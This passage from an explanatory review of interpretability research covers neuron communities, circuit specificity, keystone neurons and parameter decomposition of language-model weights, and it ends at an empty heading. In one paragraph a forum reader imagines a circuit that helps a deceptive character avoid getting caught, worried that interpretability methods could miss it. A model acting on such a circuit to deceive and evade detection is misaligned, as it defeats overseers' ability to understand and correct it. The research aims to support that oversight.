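| Silence the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Silence everything except four always-active neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Silence everything except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so the bottom row means the model barely needs 86,006 of them to predict the word after "an". The meaning of that word must come from elsewhere, since the six neurons are unlikely to encode the fact that diagnostic services are essential. Silencing six random neurons usually has almost no effect.

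Silencing only the six neurons also causes a larger divergence than silencing nearly everything in their layers. On a typical prompt of this kind, the other neurons in these layers therefore make the output worse on balance when the six are missing. Perhaps the other neurons favour words that fit the meaning, such as "crucial", and the six outweigh them when the word starts with a consonant. If so, the six are separable in that an analyst can describe their job, but part of that job is to correct for other neurons.

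The six neurons can also replace one another to a surprising degree. On 100 prompts where the community passed, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of its members, silencing every other neuron in the six layers except the always-active ones. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.68 with only the layer-14 neuron, and 0.07 with the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons together, almost as low as with all six.

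Despite this result, removing the layer-14 neuron from the full group hardly matters. Removing any one of the other five likewise leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raises it to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raises it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. An analyst who removed neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six has anything to do with "an".

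Because of this redundancy, the six neurons' effects on the prediction don't simply add up. However, no two of them are in the same layer, so they can't interact by sharing a neuron's pre-activation. Their outputs are added together in the residual stream, and the nonlinearity must come from later layers, from the rescaling steps between layers or from the conversion of scores to probabilities. A group like this is a unit that spans several layers, whereas the interference argument is mainly about groups of neurons within one layer.

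Not all communities are redundant. One group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from a mention of the file "Delta.exe". Removing a single layer-23 neuron from this group raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The "an" community is also fairly specific to that word. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7% ended in the article "an". But a community passes only if it is sufficient, so this figure would exclude cases in which one of the neurons plays a minor part in a larger computation. The researchers also tested a community only on prompts for which at least one of its neurons was important. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the six neurons handle "an" than that they do nothing else.

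### Tracing a task across the whole text

Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token, so they could not see neurons that prepare information at earlier tokens. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons might process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and others might combine them at the equals sign. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced neurons at every position in the same model, but for tasks they chose in advance.

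One of these tasks is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues measured the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average outputs, almost the entire difference remained. Replacing the outputs of those 200 with averages removed almost all of it. They counted a neuron twice if it appeared at two positions, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

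Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller than circuits made of individual neurons, which researchers had widely assumed were a poor basis for circuits. Arora and colleagues trace part of the difference to earlier comparisons that treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, although the down-projection has already mixed all the neurons together at that point. Circuits made of these entries were about 100 times as large as circuits made of the neurons' own outputs. This makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but not on each entry of the output vector.

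The rest of the improvement came from using a better method, relevance patching, to choose the neurons. It replaces each nonlinear function with the straight line through zero that gives the right output for the current input, then traces contributions through the resulting linear model. This works well for finding neurons, and the final tests used the original, nonlinear model. But a list of important neurons found this way doesn't show how their inputs interact, because the method treats each neuron as linear when assigning scores.

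Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their outputs changed the model's answer. This suggests that small groups can contribute to factual reasoning, even though communities for retrieval were rare in the unsupervised search.

### Do different tasks use different parts?

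A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They compared circuits made of large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) with circuits made of individual neurons.

They defined each example's circuit as the 10% of components or neurons with the highest importance scores, and each task's circuit as those that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy a task lost when they silenced its own circuit with the average loss when they silenced the other tasks' circuits. They did this with two ways of scoring importance, relevance patching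 and a method based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between two prompts.

| Unit and scoring method | Recurring share of an example's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
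| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The large components are consistent but hardly specific to any one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks, which is half of the MLP blocks in the model. One would expect this overlap if each block contains many unrelated computations. Silencing a whole block removes thousands of neurons and damages almost everything the model does, so an analyst learns little about the task in question. Two tasks can also share a block without sharing any neurons inside it.

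Neurons are much more specific. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlap, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But few neurons recur from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000, and if 3.9% of those recurred, that would be about 900. Recurrence may be low because science questions about different subjects need different facts, and because a 10% cut-off also admits many neurons of slight importance. The communities in Llama-3.1-8B come from a much stricter selection of five neurons per layer, and they also cover only a minority of prompts. Both results are consistent with some computations using a small recurring core of neurons and the rest using a large, changing collection.

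The results depend worryingly on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits integrated gradients produced for two different tasks shared 56% on average. Li and Subramani also found one task where silencing the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. The contrast between large components and neurons appears with both methods and is probably reliable, but the membership of any particular circuit is much less reliable.

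Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons didn't solve the problem. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried this, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Larger parts were also poor targets for training. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped the building blocks of Llama-2 and two related models into communities, according to the skills for which they seemed important. Each community had a distinctive mix of skills. But training only the community that matched a skill did not give clearly better accuracy than training an equal number of random blocks, and training the whole model worked best. A skill may depend on some blocks more than others, but it evidently isn't confined to them.

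### Groups that are separate by construction

Researchers had looked for distinct groups of neurons inside MLP layers before. In mixture-of-experts language models, each MLP layer consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In 2023, Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues reported that ordinary, dense transformers also have expert-like groups of neurons that specialise in particular functions. Later, similar work found functional groups that overlapped considerably.

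Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons that don't overlap. They recorded the activity of every neuron in several Qwen2.5 models on each text in a large sample. Their algorithm divides the neurons and the texts into the same number of modules, each with its own neurons and texts. It moves one neuron or text at a time to the module where the move most improves a score. The score is the average activity of neurons on their own module's texts, multiplied by a term that favours modules of similar size.

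The modules don't overlap because the method assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one module. It would also divide a network of completely mixed neurons this way, so the average activity within modules is more informative than the division itself. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this average was 0.53 with five modules, which means that neurons were about half a standard deviation more active than usual on their own module's texts. With twenty modules it was 1.11. This is better than standard clustering methods achieved, and it shows that neurons' activity varies with the topic, but neurons could still be quite active on other modules' texts. A neuron can also be active without affecting the model's prediction.

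The communities in Llama-3.1-8B have a milder version of the same problem. Each clustering puts a neuron into only one community, so a neuron that serves two computations can be missing from one of them. Pooling six clusterings allows a neuron to appear in different groups, but doesn't fully remove the restriction. Shilov and colleagues therefore regard the 10.3% as the coverage of their method, not as a limit on how much of the model small groups could explain. Communities from one clustering share no neurons because the method doesn't allow it, so the lack of overlap isn't evidence that the model's computations are separate.

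### Neurons that almost every computation uses

Some neurons don't belong to any one group. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 neurons are among the five most important in their layer on more than 1 prompt in 5, compared with about 1 in 2,900 if all neurons were equally important. Shilov and colleagues removed these neurons from the communities and left them switched on in every test of sufficiency.

This exemption affects what "sufficient" means. The four always-active neurons in the layers of the "an" group can't do the group's job alone, because the predictions change drastically when only those four remain. But the published tests don't show whether the group's six neurons could do it without them. A community is therefore at best a unit that works with the help of a few shared neurons.

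In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models can depend extremely heavily on such machinery. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and looked for neurons among the most active on all four. They count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, as well as those of the MLP layers, so their neurons are not the same kind of unit as the 17 always-active neurons, and the two sets need not match.

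In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, setting the outputs of 90 of these "keystone neurons" (0.007% of the total) to zero reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71% to 0%. Accuracy also fell to 0% on the other three benchmarks. Zeroing 90 random neurons left the general knowledge score at 71%. Using different prompts to identify the keystone neurons produced nearly the same set.

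The model evidently needs the outputs of keystone neurons to vary from token to token, rather than just supply a large constant that the rest of the network relies on. When Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron's output with its average value, accuracy still fell to zero. However, a model with zero accuracy can still predict text reasonably well. Removing the keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B also reduced all four scores to zero, but perplexity, a measure of the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on web text. In the Llama model it rose from 12 to 522.

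An analyst can study 17 neurons, or even 90, individually, so a few neurons that everything else depends on are not necessarily a serious obstacle to analysis. These neurons limit how separate the other groups can be, but the interference estimate suggests that much of their influence is useful or hard to avoid.

### Does each neuron have one job?

The search for communities followed a larger argument at Goodfire that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for most neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata had helped establish that explanation as a co-author of *Zoom In*. Under the new explanation, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pointed flames.

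Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new meanings from those it already has. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron mixes unrelated things.

This disagrees with the interference estimate, which implies that a neuron's meanings may well have nothing in common. If Cammarata is right, training mostly groups computations by similarity, and unrelated computations share neurons less often than the theory of superposition suggests. The neurons would then have less interference to begin with, so there would be less need for pressure against it.

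The evidence is still preliminary, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. An audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

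A later Goodfire study, *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges and colleagues, November 2026), provides further support. According to Shilov and colleagues, the study showed that short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model could predict when those neurons would be strongly active. Weak activity is harder to describe but may still matter, especially when many neurons are weakly active at once.

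The answer depends largely on what counts as one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay sets the standard too low and that several of its examples still have more than one meaning. Nanda also doubts that partial explanations of neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks.

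That objection applies even if every neuron has a single, clear meaning. A description of when a neuron is active summarises its output but leaves out which pieces of the up-projection produced that output and how they interacted.

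## How specialised and how rarely used are the parts found by decomposing weights?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple pieces and estimates which pieces the network needs for each token. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model and found that an average token needs about 2% of the pieces. This is the most direct evidence so far of specialised parts in the weights of an ordinarily trained language model. But the method favours pieces that are rarely needed, so some of the rarity may come from the method rather than the model.

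### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which has a read direction V and a write direction U. It measures how far the input points along V and outputs U multiplied by that number. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of these pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ for whatever they leave out:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The sum can have more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

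Every matrix has many such decompositions. In the four-neuron layer with shared wiring, the neurons receive a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b, where a stands for landmarks and b for months. Here are two ways to split its up-projection:

| | Reads | Writes to neurons 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First split, piece 1 | a | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| First split, piece 2 | b | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Second split, piece 1 | a + b | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
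| Second split, piece 2 | a − b | 0, 1, −1, 0 |

Both splits add up to the same matrix. If landmarks and months never appear in the same text, the first split needs only one piece per text, while the second needs both pieces for every text that mentions either subject. Parameter decomposition searches for the split that needs the fewest pieces per input, so it would arrive at the first and recover the two circuits, even though they use the same neurons.

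According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025) introduced the idea of writing a network's weights as a sum of pieces that each do one job, but did not limit the pieces to rank one. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and tested them with random removals, which made harder toy models tractable. Bushnaq and colleagues applied another version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a language model.

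### Which pieces does a token need?

A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent on every token. One can remove a subcomponent with g = 0, fully or partly, without changing the model's output, but removing one with g = 1 would change it. The second network receives the inputs to every decomposed matrix at every token of the text, including later tokens. It is also a transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number of weights being decomposed.

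During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g) r

r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. If the importance g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the subcomponent is kept at 70% of its full strength. The model's predictions should hardly change whatever values the r's take, so it must be possible to remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination. Only removing them all at once would be a much weaker test, because two large subcomponents that cancel each other out would both pass as unimportant.

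### The five training terms

Nobody can check every combination, so VPD samples some at random and searches for particularly damaging ones. Its training objective has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when r is random | Typical combinations of unimportant subcomponents are removable |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the most damaging r that a search finds | Unfavourable combinations are removable too |
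| Importance minimality | Causal importance, added up over all subcomponents | Each token needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | Importance on many tokens, more than proportionally | Subcomponents with two unrelated jobs split in two |
| Size of the remainder | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The adversarial term is one of the main changes from SPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals alone, a search could still find removals that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

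However, an unrestricted search would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add noise of 0.01 to some output, half of them positive and half negative. On a typical input the noise cancels almost completely, leaving a total of about 1 at most. A search that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of 50, and every idle circuit then looks important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same r for a given subcomponent on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise specific to one text.

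The frequency term is included because two unrelated circuits can add up to a single rank-one matrix, as happens in Gibson's network, where eight circuits can share the same starting neurons. Importance minimality gives no reason to separate them, because the combined piece is important exactly when one of the circuits is. The frequency term adds a penalty of n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens of a batch. In a training batch of 32,768 tokens, a subcomponent that is fully important on half the tokens adds a penalty of 7.0 per token. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each fully important on a quarter of the tokens reduces the total to 6.5.

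### Ten thousand subcomponents

About 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters are outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each of the model's four layers. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents to the decomposition and counted a subcomponent as in use if its average causal importance was above one millionth.

| Layer | Available | In use | Important per token | Share of those in use |
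|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

On average, each matrix has 8.5 important subcomponents per token, although its rank can be as high as 768. The 2.1% is less informative than the 205, because the percentage depends on the threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use. A stricter threshold would leave fewer subcomponents in the total and raise the percentage.

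Two independent subcomponents that are each important on 2.1% of tokens are both important on only about 1 token in 2,300, so any particular pair has little opportunity to interfere. But on a token where one subcomponent is important, about 204 others are important too.

### What do the subcomponents do?

Many subcomponents have a role that is easy to describe. In the attention matrices of layer 1, one responds to the word "it", another to "and", "or" and "but", and another to the titles and introductions of texts, especially scientific papers. Others respond to a token only in certain contexts. For example, six subcomponents in the down-projection of layer 2 respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere.

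Bushnaq and colleagues tested one of these six by changing its write direction to favour the letter "o", which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, as intended. Fine-tuning a small adjustment to the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. The edit supports their reading of these six, but they chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so it doesn't show how many of the other 9,966 are as specialised. A layer-0 subcomponent that helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost", for example, is important for female names but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones.

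A subcomponent can also respond strongly without being important. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens an attention layer looks at. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds to most forms of verbs such as "be" and "seem", but it is usually important only after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is a problem", because it has a matching key only in those cases. A subcomponent that is rarely important may therefore still be active often. For example, a subcomponent of the up-projection could send a sizeable signal to the neurons on a token where its importance is 0. Whether that signal interferes with anything on that token is a separate question.

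### Bracket closing

Closing a bracket takes many subcomponents. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that this prediction needs, again testing them against adversarial removals, and kept 158. Most seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. Removing two of them, in the down-projections of layers 2 and 3, lowers the probability to 0.046, and the model then favours other closing marks such as ")".

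Some of these subcomponents belong to larger groups, called components, that can span several matrices. For example, one component for opening angle brackets includes a subcomponent in layer 1 and two in layer 2, all in the matrices that determine what information attention moves. To form components, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise the length of a description. Each time a group of r subcomponents is important, it costs

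log₂ k + αr

where k is the number of groups and α is the price of each subcomponent. Two subcomponents that are always important together are cheaper as one group, because the description has to name only one group instead of two. If they are never important together, they are cheaper apart, because a joint group would pay for both every time.

This method compares importance only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely needed the groups, since most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. The groups are therefore much weaker evidence for modules than the subcomponents are for specialisation.

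### Subcomponents that almost every token needs

A few subcomponents are important on almost every token. In layer 1, one query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces this attention in every head that had much of it. Most of the layer's attention scores involve at least one of these two subcomponents.

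The same query subcomponent also works with more selective ones. One is a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries, which is important on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, so an always-active part can contribute to a computation that occurs only in certain contexts. An output subcomponent in layer 3's attention seems to have the more basic job of setting the typical size of the activations, and removing it destroys the bracket prediction. It resembles the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found in much larger models.

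### How well do the subcomponents reproduce the model?

The validation loss is the loss on text the model has not trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues also report how much of the original training run it would take to reach the same loss.

| What remains in the model | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
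| Important subcomponents and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Every subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the 205 or so important subcomponents on each token raises the loss by 0.23, so the probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth on average. That is a good result for such a small part of the weights, but the reduced model performs only as well as the full model did 12% of the way through training. The loss improved slowly over the rest of training, so the 12% figure makes the gap look larger than the difference in loss does.

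The table also shows that the unimportant subcomponents are useful collectively. Removing all of them gives a loss of 2.94, but leaving random amounts of them in place gives 2.84. Many probably contribute too little to outweigh the penalty for counting as important.

Adversarial removals do far more damage. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83, as if a prediction with 100% probability had fallen to 44%. It rises to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longest searches leave the model confidently wrong. The searches remove only subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant, and they use the same r for all 128 texts.

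Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, for the reason the idle circuits example illustrates, but they think a much more robust decomposition is possible. They suggest judging robustness by the removals someone would realistically want to make. An analyst who deletes the subcomponents for one subject is unlikely to remove the worst combination by accident. This test is reasonable for editing a model, but passing it is weaker support for calling the remaining subcomponents a complete account of what the model computes.

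### How much of the rarity is built in?

Two of the five terms directly reward low or infrequent importance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective instead of the model's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues list the strength of VPD's penalty on importance among the most sensitive settings. If it is too strong, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model well, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are important at once. The figure of 205 therefore depends on the chosen penalty strength, which trades accuracy for sparsity.

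However, the penalty can't make pieces rare without constraint, because VPD also requires the pieces marked as unimportant on a text to be harmless in any combination, including when they are all present. This should rule out a decomposition with a separate piece for every text, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unimportant everywhere else. Such a decomposition would be extremely sparse but reveal nothing about the model. The requirement is also meant to let analysts combine explanations of single inputs.

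VPD doesn't seem to produce narrow subcomponents just because more subcomponents are available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in each case. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all the features they were given and tended to replace broad features with several narrower ones.

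The adversarial term matters because a few subcomponents can predict accurately while leaving out part of the model's computation. For "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. When they adversarially removed some of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. Searching with such removals from the start gave 150 subcomponents, which predicted "her" with a probability of 0.443 under adversarial removals. The original six carry much of the signal for "her" but leave out how the model weighs it against other words. Drori found the same problem with small circuits in sparse models.

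The comparison with transcoders is less decisive. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD predicted text better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders to match the outputs of individual layers. When both had the same objective, the advantage disappeared, although VPD's performance depended less on being tested in the same way as it was trained. The researchers also had a language model pick out, from a set of texts, the one on which a given part was inactive. On this test, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. Transcoders are also trained to be sparse, so these comparisons don't show how much sparsity the original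 weights have.

### Edits that the method was not trained for

Stronger evidence comes from a variant by Vigouroux and Sharkey that decomposes only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in Δ. They applied it to a 12-layer model with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which normally continue with "np" and "pd". This produced 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and some common to both. When the specific ones were removed, the model no longer made the two completions, but its predictions on other text were almost unchanged.

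They then swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one for each import statement, and rescaled them to match. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its output on most other text barely changed. They tried only two pairs of subcomponents, both chosen in advance, and the swap worked on both. Training had rewarded the subcomponents for being removable but not for working after a swap, so they are unlikely to be mere products of the objective. The associations are short and memorised, which probably makes them unusually easy to isolate.

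A broader test used CSS, the language for laying out web pages, and the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The variant needed 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, compared with 9,972 for the full decomposition. A model built from only those 1,638 had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested, and it mostly predicted "the" on English text.

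Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also matter outside CSS, so deleting them all would have damaged other abilities. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One of these was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents individually made predictions worse on CSS and did not change them on other languages. The variant's training partly produces this specificity, because it also penalises importance on text outside the chosen set, but the effect on predictions is a property of the model.

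Different runs should also find the same parts if those parts belong to the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two full decompositions of the four-layer model, from different random starting points, had average best-match similarities of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would normally score much lower, so the runs found some of the same structure. But a typical subcomponent in one run had no close equivalent in the other. Agreement was much stronger for the two lines of Python.

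### What would settle it?

The most useful control would be to apply VPD to weights that should have no specialised parts, such as the shuffled matrices Filan and colleagues used to test clustering. The training runs Bushnaq and colleagues list include one without the adversarial term and several with different numbers of subcomponents, but none on random or shuffled weights.

A control with random or shuffled weights could be misleading, because the resulting network's predictions may well hardly depend on its input. Removing most of its subcomponents would then change very little, and VPD could classify few of them as important. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much of the network's dependence on its input the important subcomponents reproduce, and plot that against their number. If the trained model needed far fewer subcomponents than the shuffled one for the same accuracy,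 the difference would have to come from how training arranged the weights.

It would also help to decompose a network in which every part is known to be necessary on every input. In the toy models where parameter decomposition has recovered the correct mechanisms, those mechanisms were also rarely used. One such model has 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature. When Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three of the features, their variant of the method found exactly the three corresponding mechanisms. This shows that the method can find rarely used mechanisms, but not that it would report frequently used ones correctly.

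Until someone runs these controls, the evidence suggests that many of the subcomponents are really specialised, particularly those that support precise edits. The 2.1% figure is much less certain and should not be treated as a constant of the model.

### Are the important circuits rare at all?

One reader of the forum post announcing VPD raised a different objection, that the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many tokens. The reader's example was a circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid getting caught. It might be active on one token in 10,000 in a model trained only to predict text, but much more often after later training if it were driving dangerous behaviour. A method that relies on circuits being rarely active could then miss the ones that matter most for safety.

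One of the developers replied that VPD can find parts that are constantly in use, such as the pair that directs attention to recent tokens. It would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. If they were active slightly less often, separating them should in theory lower the training loss, unless they were always active together. The developer didn't know whether the method could do this in practice.

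The two splits of the four-neuron layer show why. Suppose landmarks and months appear independently, each in half of all texts. The correct split needs an average of 1 piece per text, and the mixed split needs 1.5, since both of its pieces are necessary whenever either subject appears. If each subject appears in 90% of texts, the averages are 1.8 and 1.98. If both appear in every text, both splits need 2 pieces, and the importance penalty does not favour the correct one. The reply is right in principle, but the incentive becomes very weak for circuits that are nearly always active, and a small error elsewhere in training could outweigh it.

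This limits what we can conclude from a low average. VPD is least reliable for circuits that run together on almost every token, where interference would do the most harm, and best at separating those that, according to the interference estimate, have the least opportunity to interfere.

### Larger models

So far, VPD has not worked well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In their coherence test, a language model had to find the odd one out among five texts, so guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 Small, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. Removing the VPD subcomponents that seemed to affect a chosen feature of Qwen's activations was no more precise than removing random ones.

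Their own method scored 0.57 on Qwen, and its edits were 6.7 times as precise as random ones. The method ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the model's activations, so the piece is active exactly when the feature is. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final predictions. Those changes may be a poor guide to a matrix with many layers after it.

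The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise adjusting it for each model, and they found that VPD often produced subcomponents that were active far too much or far too little. But adjusting the penalty automatically during training didn't solve the problem on the larger models, and neither did ignoring low importance values.

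The new method's success on Qwen also doesn't show that the model's weights are rarely used. Cao and colleagues chose the sparsity themselves, fixing the average number of active pieces at 32 per token, out of 36,864. They also dropped two of VPD's requirements, that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that the inactive ones be removable in any combination. In their tests, adding either requirement to a closely related method mostly made the results worse. The pieces they found in Qwen can be specialised and useful for editing, but they don't show that the model could work without the rest of the matrix on a given token.

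## How strongly do these parts interact at the neurons?

Subcomponents that each do one job are much easier to study if they also don't interact at the neurons. When Bushnaq and colleagues traced predictions such as the closing bracket, they used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones. Each estimate is one number for one prompt, so it doesn't show how the influence would change if another subcomponent were absent. They point out that nobody could compute the model's output from these estimates without access to the model.

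In an MLP layer, the difficulty arises at the neurons, where all the up-projection's subcomponents can interact. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made a rough measurement of these interactions. (Attention layers cause a similar difficulty, which they did not measure.)

### The interaction matrix

For a subcomponent c of the up-projection, let w be its weight on a neuron, and let s be its activation on a token multiplied by its causal importance there. The activation is how far the input points along the subcomponent's read direction. Let w′ and s′ be the same quantities for another subcomponent, c′. The interaction matrix I then has the entry

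I(c, c′) = (Σ |w w′| / Σ w²) × (Σ |s s′| / Σ s²)

The first bracket, whose sums run over neurons, is the weight overlap. It is large if both subcomponents have large weights on the same neurons. The second, whose sums run over tokens, is the activation overlap. It is large if both subcomponents are important and strongly active on the same tokens. Dividing by c's own squares makes every diagonal entry equal to 1. An entry far below 1 is supposed to mean that c′ hardly affects what c does.

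The PDF version of the paper misprints this formula, multiplying both activations by the causal importance of c. The web version multiplies each activation by its own subcomponent's importance, which matches the explanation under the formula in both versions. The difference can be large. If c′ is active on ten tokens but important on only one, the misprinted formula counts all ten.

Because a subcomponent has the same weights on every token, multiplying the two separate overlaps gives the same result as multiplying the sizes of the two contributions to the pre-activation at each neuron and token, then adding up the products. I(c, c′) is therefore an average of how large the contributions from c′ are compared with those from c, weighted most heavily where c contributes most.

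### A worked example

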